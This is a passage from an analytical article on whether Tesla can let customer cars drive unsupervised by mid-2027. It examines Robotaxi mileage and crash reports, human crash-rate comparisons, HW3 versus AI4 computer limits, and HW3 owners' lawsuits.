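Electrek raises a different objection, that Musk's reason for waiting would keep Tesla from ever expanding widely, since developers are always working on safety improvements. That goes too far, because Musk was waiting for one particular version, and only before expanding to a very large scale. Later improvements may also be too small to justify a delay. But Tesla has not said what level of safety would be enough. Until it does, it can cite caution to justify any date, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is getting closer.

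### What the record says about 2027

Tesla missed every date up to the end of 2025 that Musk gave for unsupervised driving in private cars. This is good evidence that his forecasts tend to be too early, so an owner should treat a new date from Tesla as closer to the earliest likely date than to the middle of the range.

Musk's missed dates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they were not separate failures. Someone who predicts every January that a half-built bridge will open by December will be wrong each year until it opens. The tenth mistake adds little to the ninth, and the bridge may still be nearly finished. Musk's record is evidence of how he makes forecasts, not of how good version 15 is. The performance of Tesla's taxis is much better evidence of that.

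The older forecasts are also a poor guide because Tesla had no driverless cars in service anywhere when Musk made them. The forecasts since the start of 2025 are more comparable, and Tesla eventually met some of those about its own fleet. The first Austin rides without staff came seven months after the original date and three weeks after the revised one. Tesla reached its target of eight metropolitan areas just over ten months late. It has not met other targets. It still offers rides to far less than half the American population, and in early December it ran taxis without staff in two states, compared with the dozen Musk had hoped for by the end of 2026. If fleet enrolment slipped past the end of June 2027 by only as much as the targets Tesla did meet, it would begin between late July 2027 and May 2028. That range is rough and probably too early, because it rests on three delays and leaves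 out the targets still unmet. All three delays also concern cars that Tesla owns, cleans and repairs itself.

The delays have done Tesla little harm in court. Investors sued in 2023, saying Musk had misled them about when self-driving would arrive. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were corporate "puffery", meaning vague optimism that no sensible investor relies on. The investors were free to try again, but the dismissal suggests that Tesla can give an optimistic date without much legal risk.

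The October forecast might be more reliable than earlier ones because it covers less, is for a less distant date, and came from Elluswamy.

The smaller scope helps because Tesla's cars already drive unsupervised in the Robotaxi zones, and an owner's Model Y with the same equipment should be able to drive the same streets. Musk's 2016 and 2019 forecasts depended on software that did not exist. But his forecasts in July 2025 and April 2026 were also limited to certain places, and Tesla missed both dates. Enrolling cars in a fleet also adds management work that personal use doesn't require.

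Tesla has missed dates that were as close as its new one, and closer, so the shorter horizon is only a weak reason to trust the new date. The target is now the second quarter of 2027, which is nearer than the two or three years Musk used to allow. On 21 October, the last day of that quarter was 252 days away. Musk had 253 days left when he said in April 2025 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars by the end of the year, and 253 again when he guessed the fourth quarter in April 2026. In July 2025 he forecast personal use by the end of that year, with only 161 days left.

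Elluswamy's part in it is harder to judge. He runs the work, so he ought to know more than Musk about what remains, and he has not spent ten years giving dates in public. One of his forecasts has held so far. In July he said that Robotaxi's weekly unsupervised miles would keep growing at double-digit rates for the rest of the year. Growth of 10% a week would have multiplied the total by about three and a half by the October call, but it rose nearly ninefold, from 380,000 miles to more than 3.3 million.

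Elluswamy also said in July that the time needed to open a new city would keep falling towards zero, but Robotaxi opened in no new cities between 21 July and 2 November. He seems to have been right about how fast an existing service could grow but too hopeful about how soon it could start somewhere new. The same may be true of his forecasts for fleet enrolment, which will be a new service.

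## What the Robotaxi service shows about readiness

Tesla plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised first in the places where its own taxis already do. The taxis' performance is therefore the best available evidence of whether Tesla can meet the 2027 date, because it shows how the software drives when nobody in the car is watching, though only on streets and at hours that Tesla has chosen.

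### Where and when the cars drive

In October Tesla was running taxis without staff on board in six metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Most of the service zones cover a small part of their city. Lambert describes the Miami zone as mostly West Miami, with a strip running towards Doral and Sweetwater. He says the Orlando and Tampa zones are similarly small. Within them, the cars keep to low-speed routes, largely stay off highways and avoid areas that are harder to drive in.

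The service is further along in Austin. In its early months, Gizmodo put Tesla's zone there at 42 square miles, less than half of Waymo's 90. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla has since enlarged the zone, most recently adding the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. The Cybercab operates only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to add Miami on 10 December.

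The service also closes at night. Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October, and a machine-written brief on the Chinese news site DoNews gives the hours as 6 a.m. to midnight. According to the *Methodology* of Robotaxi Tracker, a volunteer project that counts the cars, 24-hour service in Austin began in December 2025, when Tesla employees were still riding along. Tesla may therefore have shortened the hours when it took its staff out. Waymo says crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day, so closing at midnight avoids some of the riskiest driving.

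Tesla runs its Bay Area service under a California charter permit, which covers ordinary taxis with drivers, as Electrek reports in *Tesla seems to say Robotaxi launch will be pushed back*. Those rides are evidence about FSD (Supervised), not unsupervised driving.

Even in Texas, Tesla withdrew its staff slowly. In April, Electrek wrote that the company had offered very few rides without an employee on board, and that staff often watched those rides from outside the car. Bonk (2026) concluded only in August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be operating unsupervised. Nearly all the useful evidence therefore dates from the second half of 2026.

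### How many cars and how many miles

Texas published its first official count of robotaxis on 28 May 2026. Tesla had registered 42 in the state and Waymo 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated that there were 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis. The agency gave that estimate when it opened a file on a petition alleging that the cars speed in active school zones. It has yet to grant or deny the petition.

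In early December Robotaxi Tracker listed more than 1,300 vehicles. The count relies on volunteers who photograph number plates, so it can miss cars. It can also overstate the working fleet, because a car spotted a year ago stays in the total. Electrek noted in September that only a small fraction of the Model Ys registered as Robotaxis in Austin were running at any one time.

The mileage is better documented, because Tesla has published it at intervals since July:

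| Date in 2026 | Cumulative unsupervised miles |
|---|---|
| 22 July | More than 380,000 |
| 3 September | About 1 million |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million |
| 18 October | 3.1 million |
| 2 December | More than 10 million, perhaps including supervised miles |

Tesla announced the figure of 10 million "autonomous" miles in a post on X without giving details. Kothari could not tell whether it included rides with staff on board or testing before the service opened.

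A rough check suggests that the 10 million total need not include supervised miles. Tesla's best week before the October call came to 558,000 miles, and an analyst on the call put growth at about 15% a week, according to 苏. If growth had continued at that pace from 18 October, the fleet would have passed 9 million unsupervised miles by 2 December. The rest could have come from slightly faster growth or from supervised miles, since Tesla had driven 650,000 paid miles in Austin by January 2026, nearly all with an employee in the car. It is safest to treat 10 million as an upper limit on Tesla's unsupervised miles.

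### The crash reports

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it requires from companies that run automated cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to Tesla, counts 43 Robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. An employee was monitoring the car in 19 of them. In the other 24, nobody on board was in charge of the car. Three of those crashes happened each month from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September.

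Tesla's mileage figures suggest that its driverless cars have crashed less often per mile over time, although Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than miles. The fleet had driven perhaps 450,000 unsupervised miles by the end of July, with nine crashes, or about 20 per million miles. In August and September it drove about 1.5 million more and had 15 crashes, or about 10 per million. The numbers are small enough that luck could explain part of the improvement, but they don't suggest that the cars got worse as the fleet grew.

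Most of these crashes seem to have been minor. The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver.

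In September, a driverless Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour while passing roadworks, and one of its two riders reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the account Tesla gave NHTSA. A human driver might well have hit the same pothole, but private cars driving unsupervised would also have to handle roadworks.

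In the five most revealing crash reports, a Tesla employee had taken over the car remotely and was steering it when it hit something. Three of these crashes have happened since Tesla began removing its monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself when the employee took over. Motorhead blames Tesla for all five.

Engineers distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person advises the car ("go round the lorry on the left") but the software still drives. A level 4 car may use either, provided it can bring itself to a safe stop without help. But remote driving shows which situations the software couldn't handle. Motorhead found no description of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Crash reports can't show how often Tesla's remote drivers take over and avoid a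 crash, which would better measure how much the cars still depend on them.

### What Tesla has withheld, and its reply

For the service's first months, outsiders could learn little about individual crashes. In February 2026, Tesla was still redacting every written account in NHTSA's database as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox and two other developers published theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Tesla had also taken five months to update its report on a July 2025 crash to show that someone had been hospitalized.

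Tesla has since released its written accounts of the crashes. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, an article by a shop that sells Tesla accessories, draws on them for 17 crashes and attributes many of those to other drivers. Tesla's reporting still has gaps. In two of the five remote-driving crashes, Tesla mentioned a remote operator only in the written account, not in the part of the form for recording who was driving. Lambert says Tesla keeps drivers in its California cars because it does not want to give the state the data that a more automated service would have to report.

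Tesla has replied to its critics that the crashes do not matter much. On the July earnings call, Elluswamy cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" and said that other road users had run into Tesla's stationary cars. Compton (2026) reported the claim that day in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The cars had crashed several times by then, so the claim depends largely on what Tesla counts as "notable".

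In its October safety report, Tesla claimed no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles. Using police data, it estimated that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance. The claim of no injuries is hard to reconcile with the Dallas report. Tesla may have left that crash out because the car hit a pothole rather than another road user, or because the rider's account was its only evidence of the medical visit. A reader who relied on the safety report alone would miss the injury most relevant to the comparison with human drivers.

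### Counting crashes fairly

Critics say Robotaxis crash far more often than human drivers. Bloomberg counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles during the period with monitors, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) concludes that Robotaxis crash four times as often. EVXL puts the rate at up to eight times the human rate when it uses NHTSA's figure of one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles.

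The second comparison is unfair to Tesla because a robotaxi company has to report even a scraped bumper, which most drivers would never mention to the police. Tesla and Waymo both cite an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes that only damage property, and about 32% of those that injure someone, are not reported to police.

The other problem is that human crash rates can count either crashes or the vehicles involved in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi company divides its own cars' crashes by their miles, so the fair comparison is with the human rate per vehicle. Waymo calculates both rates from national data for 2022. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes, or 1.9 per million miles, but those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles.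 An average driver is therefore in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, not every 500,000.

Adding unreported crashes would raise the human rate from 3.3 to between 5 and 8 crashes per million miles. Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in almost 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. That is still higher than the human rate, but not eight times higher, and the remaining difference could come from contacts too slight for a human driver to count.

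Waymo is not obviously better on this measure. If most of the 2,700 reports that Motorhead counted are Waymo's, the company has filed roughly 8 to 10 per million driverless miles. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Raw crash counts mostly measure how often a car gets bumped in city traffic. The number of crashes that hurt people is what distinguishes good drivers from bad ones, and Tesla has only a short record on that measure compared with Waymo's long one.

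### Tesla and Waymo

In late October, Musk replied "It was never a real contest" to an X user who had posted a chart of driverless miles in Austin and commented that Tesla's battle with Waymo for the city might already be over.

The chart's figures were accurate, but they covered different periods. Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week to 18 October, up 30% on the week before and Tesla's highest weekly total so far. The chart compared this with a weekly average of about 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, noticed that Waymo's average was for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

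Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationwide in that quarter, seven times the 558,000 miles Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo also has a larger fleet. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported that Waymo had 3,500 vehicles, operated in 11 cities and provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week in June. The gap in miles has probably narrowed since October because Tesla's fleet has been growing quickly.

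Tesla's two figures also show how much its service depends on one city. If both are for the same week, as seems likely, almost four-fifths of Tesla's unsupervised miles were driven in Austin. The other five metropolitan areas shared about 120,000 miles, an average of 24,000 each. There is now respectable evidence that Tesla's software can drive by itself in Austin but hardly any that it can do so in Tampa or Orlando, so owners in those two cities have little reason to expect an early place in the programme.

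Waymo has published far more about safety than Tesla has. Its researchers compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and by June 2026 the company had extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

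Waymo made these calculations itself, but anyone can repeat them because it publishes the mileage and identifies each crash report it used. It also adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a smaller reduction of 68% in crashes compared with human drivers, and treats Austin as an exception. Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, so the two sets of figures may cover different kinds of crash.

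Tesla's safety report is a start on the same sort of evidence. It rests on about a ninetieth of Waymo's mileage.

### What a clean record can prove

If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, it is reasonable to rule out a rate of such crashes above about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that crashes happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile, so the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3, and smaller at higher crash rates.

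Tesla's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in their first 2 million miles, through the end of September. When no crashes have occurred, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the miles driven, which here is 150 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so Tesla's record shows only that its cars are less than about 125 times as deadly as human drivers.

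To bring the upper limit down to the human rate, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million). Waymo, which has been running driverless cars since 2020, passed that distance only in the second quarter of 2026. For Tesla to reach it by the end of June 2027, starting from 10 million on 2 December, its cars would have to average 8 million miles a week for 30 weeks, about twice what Waymo was driving in the spring. If Tesla keeps to its date, it will almost certainly have to open its fleet to customers' cars before it can show from experience that the software kills fewer people than human drivers do.

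More common crashes give an answer much sooner. The human rates below for the last three rows are Waymo's estimates for Austin.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.012 | 250 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 2.32 | 1.3 million |
| Any injury | 3.25 | 0.9 million |

In July, Tesla did not meet even the easiest standard in the table. Live in the Future, a small website, calculated that a human driver would have about a 35% chance of driving 380,000 miles without the kind of crash Elluswamy seemed to mean. His "zero notable incidents" is therefore only weak evidence that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers.

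If Tesla is right that no airbag had gone off in two million miles, the upper limit for airbag crashes is 1.5 per million miles, clearly below the 2.32 for human drivers in Austin.

The calculation for injuries has to count one event instead of none, because a passenger was hurt in Dallas. The 3 in the rule then becomes about 4.7, and the upper limit at 2 million miles is 2.4 injury crashes per million. That is below the human rate of 3.25 in Austin, so Tesla's cars probably injure people less often than the average driver there. One injury in 2 million miles is consistent with Tesla's cars being as good as Waymo's, which have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, but also with their being more than four times worse.

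The conclusion depends on the human crash rate of 3.25, which may be too high. Waymo calculated it for the streets its own cars use, at all hours. Tesla's taxis keep to slower roads, avoid the difficult districts and stop at midnight, and a human who drove that way would also crash less. The human rate also varies considerably between cities. In Phoenix it is 1.95, and Tesla could not have beaten that over its 2 million miles.

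Tesla's evidence was stronger by 18 October. With one injury in 3.1 million miles, assuming there were no others in October, the upper limit on its injury rate drops to 1.5 per million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have nine injury crashes over that distance, or 2.9 per million miles, about twice that limit. Tesla's choice of roads and hours could still explain the difference, but only if it made driving about half as dangerous as usual. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing where its cars drive, as Waymo does.

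These calculations also assume that a single version of the software drove all the miles. Tesla keeps changing the software, and the version customers are due to receive drove few of these miles in its finished form. A new version might be safer overall and still make mistakes that the old one did not.

### From Tesla's taxis to private cars

A good record for Tesla's fleet would still not show that private cars could match it, even with identical software on identical streets.

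One reason is the condition of the cars. NHTSA lists the Robotaxis as 2026 models, so none has had time to wear out. A customer's Model Y may have spent four winters outdoors. Its tyres may be nearly bald, which lengthens its stopping distance, or a repair shop may have refitted a camera slightly crooked. A supervising driver may notice that the car has begun to brake late, but in an enrolled car the first person able to notice might be a passenger who has never been in it before.

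Dirty cameras are a more ordinary and probably more frequent problem. The software has no lidar to fall back on, so a film of road salt on a lens blocks part of its view. Tesla can have its own cars wiped down between shifts, but an owner who enrols a car from her driveway may not have looked at the rear camera for a month. The software could keep the car from starting until someone cleans the camera, which would be safe but would leave the car earning nothing. If the lens gets dirty during a shift, someone has to go out to the car to clean it.

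Inspection could deal with much of this. Airlines and taxi firms check their vehicles on a schedule, and Tesla could require owners to bring their cars in every few weeks. In his October remarks on fleet management, as 苏 records them, Elluswamy did not say who would inspect customers' cars or how often. Stricter rules would bring enrolled cars closer to the fleet's safety record, but fewer owners would enroll.

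Charging is easier to arrange, though it costs money. Tesla has filed plans for charging stations in Arizona that only Robotaxis will use, and enrolled cars could share them if Tesla built enough. Otherwise an enrolled car would have to go home to charge, which works only if home is inside the zone and somebody is there to plug it in. An owner who lives outside the zone would have to drive the car in before it could carry passengers.

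Remote help may be the hardest part to extend. Tesla's cars sometimes get stuck and need a person to drive them out remotely. If each car needed this once a week, a fleet of 1,300 would need help about 190 times a day. Tesla has 1.74 million FSD subscriptions, and if owners enrolled 1% of those cars, they would add about 2,500 calls a day. Tesla would have to hire and train far more remote drivers or improve the software so that cars need them much less often. Remote drivers also don't guarantee safety, as the five crashes show.

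All of this applies to fleet enrolment, where Tesla would still choose the roads and the hours. With personal unsupervised use, the owner would choose them, and the taxis' record would be much weaker evidence of readiness. The biggest gap is on highways, which the Robotaxis largely avoid, so they have produced almost no evidence of how the software would manage there with nobody watching. In October, by Motorhead's reading of Tesla's safety data, city streets accounted for 42% of the miles that customers drove with FSD (Supervised), which leaves 58% for highways. Between January and September, Tesla's driver-assistance systems were in use in 950 crashes that set off airbags, 536 of them on highways.

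## Which customer cars could run it

Only some private Teslas have a computer that Tesla considers good enough for unsupervised driving. Tesla has delivered slightly more than 10 million cars. About 4 million have HW3, which Tesla has ruled out, and cars built before 2019 have even older computers. At most about 6 million cars therefore have AI4, and the 2027 date can apply only to them.

A car's age does not always indicate which computer it has. Tesla began fitting AI4 in 2023, but its German factory was still building cars with HW3 in spring 2024, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026).

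### Why HW3 is too slow

Musk first admitted in January 2025 that HW3 fell short, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. In April 2026 he explained that HW3 has one eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from its memory.

Tesla's driving software is a neural network, which consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Tesla sets them by training the network on recordings of driving. Many times a second, the car's computer combines the latest camera images with the parameters, one layer of the network after another, to produce commands for the steering and brakes.

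The parameters sit in memory chips beside the processor. The processor's own fast storage is far too small to hold the whole network, so it has to fetch the parameters again for every pass. If they arrive more slowly than the processor can use them, a faster processor won't speed up the passes. The maximum number of passes per second is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the network. Data centres ease this limit by fetching the parameters once and using them for many customers' requests together, but a car has only one scene to process.

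The type of network makes the problem worse. The Driven's *Musk delays release of Roadster, Optimus and unsupervised FSD* quotes Musk as saying that bandwidth is "the chokepoint" for an auto-regressive transformer. This type of network produces its output one piece at a time and feeds each piece back in before working out the next, as a chatbot does with words. The computer has to fetch the parameters again for each piece, so if the car's next move took five pieces to describe, it would fetch them five times.

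Musk has said that the network grew from about 1 billion parameters in FSD version 14 to about 10 billion in version 15, as reported in *Tesla FSD v15* (Schock, 2026). The table shows what that means for each computer, assuming one byte per parameter.

| Computer | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Most passes per second, 1 billion parameters | Most passes per second, 10 billion parameters | Distance covered at 70 mph between passes of the larger network |
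|---|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 in practice | 28 | 28 | 2.8 | 11 metres |
| HW3 as designed | 68 | 68 | 6.8 | 4.6 metres |
| AI4 | 224 | 224 | 22 | 1.4 metres |

These figures are rough upper limits, not measurements. Tesla could raise them by storing the parameters more compactly or running parts of the network less often. But either change would speed up AI4 by the same factor, so HW3 would still be eight times slower.

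The table has two rows for HW3 because Musk told shareholders on 3 December that it had an eighth of AI4's bandwidth instead of the third Tesla had intended. He said the reduction came from another company's design for the chip's network controller. According to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), he said this looked like a hardware defect and did not name the supplier. An eighth of AI4's bandwidth is 28 gigabytes per second, about 40% of the 68 Tesla advertised for HW3 in 2019.

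HW3 would probably have been too slow for version 15 even without the defect. It would still make only about seven passes a second with the larger network, less than a third of AI4's rate. It might have run a network of intermediate size, but nobody outside Tesla knows whether one would be safe enough to drive unsupervised.

Published figures for AI4's bandwidth also differ. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) puts it at about 384 gigabytes per second, which would give HW3 about 48. The lower figure of 224 fits Musk's account better, because it is 3.3 times the 68 that Tesla advertised for HW3, while 384 is 5.6 times that figure.

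### Whether AI4 is enough

According to Tesla's transcript of the April call, Musk said it looked as though the AI4 computer could drive unsupervised at "far greater than human safety levels", so cars did not need AI5 yet. Tesla's taxis support part of this claim, because they have driven millions of miles on AI4 without anyone supervising. The computer can clearly run software that handles chosen streets in Austin, but it may not be able to run whatever software Tesla eventually needs for a snow-covered mountain road.

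Tesla keeps revising AI4, which Electrek takes as a sign that the computer has little capacity to spare. In January 2026 Tesla began fitting some Model Ys with a version, which Electrek calls AI4.5, that seems to have three chips instead of two. In April Musk announced another version, AI4 Plus, for about the middle of 2027. It would double the memory per chip to 32 gigabytes and increase computing power and bandwidth by roughly 10%. Musk, however, said Tesla was making this change because AI4's parts are ageing and it wants to use a newer generation of memory.

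Electrek's suspicion has some basis. At one byte per parameter, version 15 would fill 10 of the 16 gigabytes available to each AI4 chip, so a network twice the size would not fit. It would fit on AI4 Plus, but that computer has only 10% more bandwidth, so it would run the larger network at little more than half the speed at which AI4 runs version 15. AI4 Plus would therefore help if AI4 has too little memory, but hardly at all if AI4 is too slow.

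WinFuture reports that Tesla has dropped a planned AI4.5 because of memory bandwidth problems. This seems to conflict with Electrek's report that Tesla was already shipping an AI4.5 in January, unless the two outlets are using the name for different boards.

The AI5 chip is unlikely to help Tesla meet the 2027 date. In June 2024 Musk expected to put it in cars in the second half of 2025. By November 2025 he had moved the date to mid-2027, because Tesla would need several hundred thousand finished boards before it could switch its production lines, according to Electrek's *Tesla delays next-gen AI5 chip to mid-2027*. In April 2026 he said the first AI5 chips would go to Optimus and data centres, and he gave no date for cars.

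Musk still expects volume production of AI5 in the second quarter of 2027, and 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) puts the chip's computing power at about ten times AI4's. But AI5 uses a lot of electricity. WinFuture says this could shorten a car's range, and that Tesla is still looking into lower-power versions for cars. Any customer car that drives unsupervised by June 2027 will almost certainly use AI4.

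AI4 cars also differ in their cameras. When an analyst asked in April about cameras dazzled by the sun, Moravy said that Tesla had changed the cameras in newer cars some months earlier. Another executive said that FSD would no longer run if residue blocked a camera's view, and Musk added that owners would have to clean the inside of the windscreen. A supervising driver can tolerate a camera that works poorly at sunset, but an enrolled car might have to stop operating for the evening, so Tesla would have good reason to enrol its newest cars first.

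### Version 15

The October date for customer cars depends on version 15, which Musk also wanted finished before any very large expansion because it would be safer. Tesla describes version 15 as an upgrade to every part of the network that turns camera images into driving commands. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the main change is a new vision encoder, the part that identifies what is on the road from the images. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in Optimus. In September, Elluswamy had said to expect version 15 to detect hazards earlier and react faster.

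Tesla began sending the software to customers on 21 November, ahead of the end-of-2026 date Musk had hoped for. At first it went only to revised Model Ys built since about the end of 2025, and only in the United States and Canada, as Schock (2026) reported the next day in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*. Tesla plans a wide release in December.

Owners with version 15 still have to supervise it. Schock (2026) points out in *FSD 15 ist da* that Tesla does not mention autonomous driving in the release notes, although Musk says the taxis run the same version. Tesla has given itself four to seven months to get from supervised version 15 to the first enrolled cars, counting from the first customer release to some point in the second quarter.

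Tesla says the new encoder makes critical interventions, in which a human has to step in to prevent something dangerous, 25 times less frequent. It hasn't published the rate or the data behind it. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate that version 15 would then go about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, or about four years for someone who drives 12,500 miles a year.

One critical intervention every 50,000 miles would be a remarkable improvement for a supervised system, but it might not be enough for an unsupervised one. Owners were driving 29 million miles a day in late April, so at that rate they would have to step in about 580 times a day. Without a supervisor, some of those cases would end harmlessly, because drivers often take over too early, and others would end in a crash. Tesla would need to know what proportion would crash before it let owners sleep, though fleet enrolment would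 require less.

Tesla can estimate that proportion. Elluswamy said on the April call that whenever one of its test drivers intervenes, its engineers simulate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Tesla also monitors safety metrics across customers' cars. With a wide release in December, it could gather more than 100 million supervised miles on version 15 within weeks, far more than its taxis have driven in total. This is one of the better reasons to think the 2027 date is achievable. But the simulations depend on accurately predicting how other drivers would have reacted, and Tesla has not published any results that outsiders could check.

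### What Tesla has offered HW3 owners

Tesla sold FSD for as much as $15,000 and told buyers their cars already had all the necessary hardware. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 people with HW3 cars bought it. Since April, Tesla has discussed three options for these buyers.

Tesla has delivered only one of these, the reduced version of its software. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said in April that engineers would distil version 14 for HW3, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Tesla began releasing this "v14 Lite" in June. A driver has to supervise it, as with version 14 on AI4. On 3 December Musk neither promised version 15 for HW3 nor ruled it out.

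The second offer was a discount for owners who traded in their car for one with AI4. Musk announced it in April without giving an amount or a starting date, and he had given neither by December. Reports also differ on what the offer includes. WinFuture understood him to mean that owners could move their FSD purchase to the new car and also get a discount, while Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, wrote that they would get one or the other. Moving the purchase could be worth a lot, because Tesla has stopped selling FSD outright in most markets and the owner would otherwise have to pay a monthly fee.

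Tesla's third idea was to refit the cars. Musk said in April that Tesla would have to replace both the computer and the cameras. He proposed doing the work in small factories in major metropolitan areas because service centres would be too slow. When asked in July whether Tesla still planned the upgrades, he was vaguer, saying they would be "financially sensible at some point" and that he would rather fit a later computer than AI4, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). His remarks in December did not revive the plan, and Schock regards it as practically dead.

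In October, shareholders asked when HW3 owners would know whether they could upgrade for free, and when Tesla would "provide a clear plan". Holders of 652,900 shares backed the question, which ranked it fifth. Lambert reports that Axelrod skipped it but read out nine others, some of them ranked lower. Tesla seems unlikely to have overlooked a question ranked so high. No analyst brought up HW3 either.

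The refit seems possible. In August Michal Gapinski, an independent enthusiast, announced that a team had put an AI4 computer into a 2022 Model 3 built with HW3. According to 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026), the team used adapters to keep the camera cables, but every camera has to be replaced because HW3 cameras have 1.2 megapixels and AI4 cameras have 5. The car could be driven and its first new camera was working. This does not show that the car could run FSD, let alone drive unsupervised.

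One analyst guessed that Tesla might charge $3,000 to $5,000 for such an upgrade. If the work cost Tesla about as much, refitting 300,000 cars would cost $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with a third-quarter net profit of $787 million. Refitting all 4 million HW3 cars would cost $12 billion to $20 billion. Tesla could afford to keep its word to the people who bought FSD, but Musk's idea of converting every HW3 car looks far-fetched.

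### The owners' lawsuits

Owners have brought class actions in the United States, China and Australia. In the American cases, HW3 owners allege that Tesla misrepresented for years what their cars could do. WinFuture reports that a separate group organised from the Netherlands had about 9,500 verified members in 42 countries by December and was preparing legal action. Its members want refunds for FSD and compensation for their cars' lost value.

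Tesla has said publicly that it expected HW3 to be good enough, but that unsupervised driving turned out to need more computing power than anyone at the company had thought. Musk said of HW3 in April, "We did think at one point it would." In its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla stopped saying that all its cars had the hardware for self-driving.

Musk's remarks about a defect make that explanation harder to defend. If HW3 delivered only 40% of the bandwidth Tesla advertised, owners can argue that they got a faulty product, whatever Tesla believed about the future. WinFuture notes that a court may treat a defect differently from a misjudgement. Much could depend on when Tesla found out, which Musk did not say. Its engineers have been writing software for HW3 since 2019, so it would be surprising if they had only recently noticed the shortfall.

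Tesla could reply that the defect made no difference because even a faultless HW3 would have been too slow for version 15. That might reduce what Tesla owes for the defect, but Tesla would also be admitting that the hardware was inadequate as designed.

The "puffery" defence that Tesla used successfully against investors in 2024 is of limited help here, because a statement that a car already has the necessary hardware is a claim about the product that a buyer can reasonably rely on. Owners with AI4 have a weaker case for now. Their hardware may yet prove sufficient, so they can complain mainly about lateness, and the move to 2027 adds only slightly to that complaint.

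### What the delay means for three owners

The delay hardly affects someone who bought a Model 3 with HW3 in 2021 and paid $10,000 for FSD, because Musk had already ruled that car out on the April call where he guessed at a fourth-quarter release. The owner can keep using v14 Lite, trade the car in or wait for the courts to rule. If anything, the later date is a reason not to hurry, because a replacement bought today would need supervising until at least the second quarter of 2027. Tesla may also announce better terms before then, particularly if the lawsuits go badly for it.

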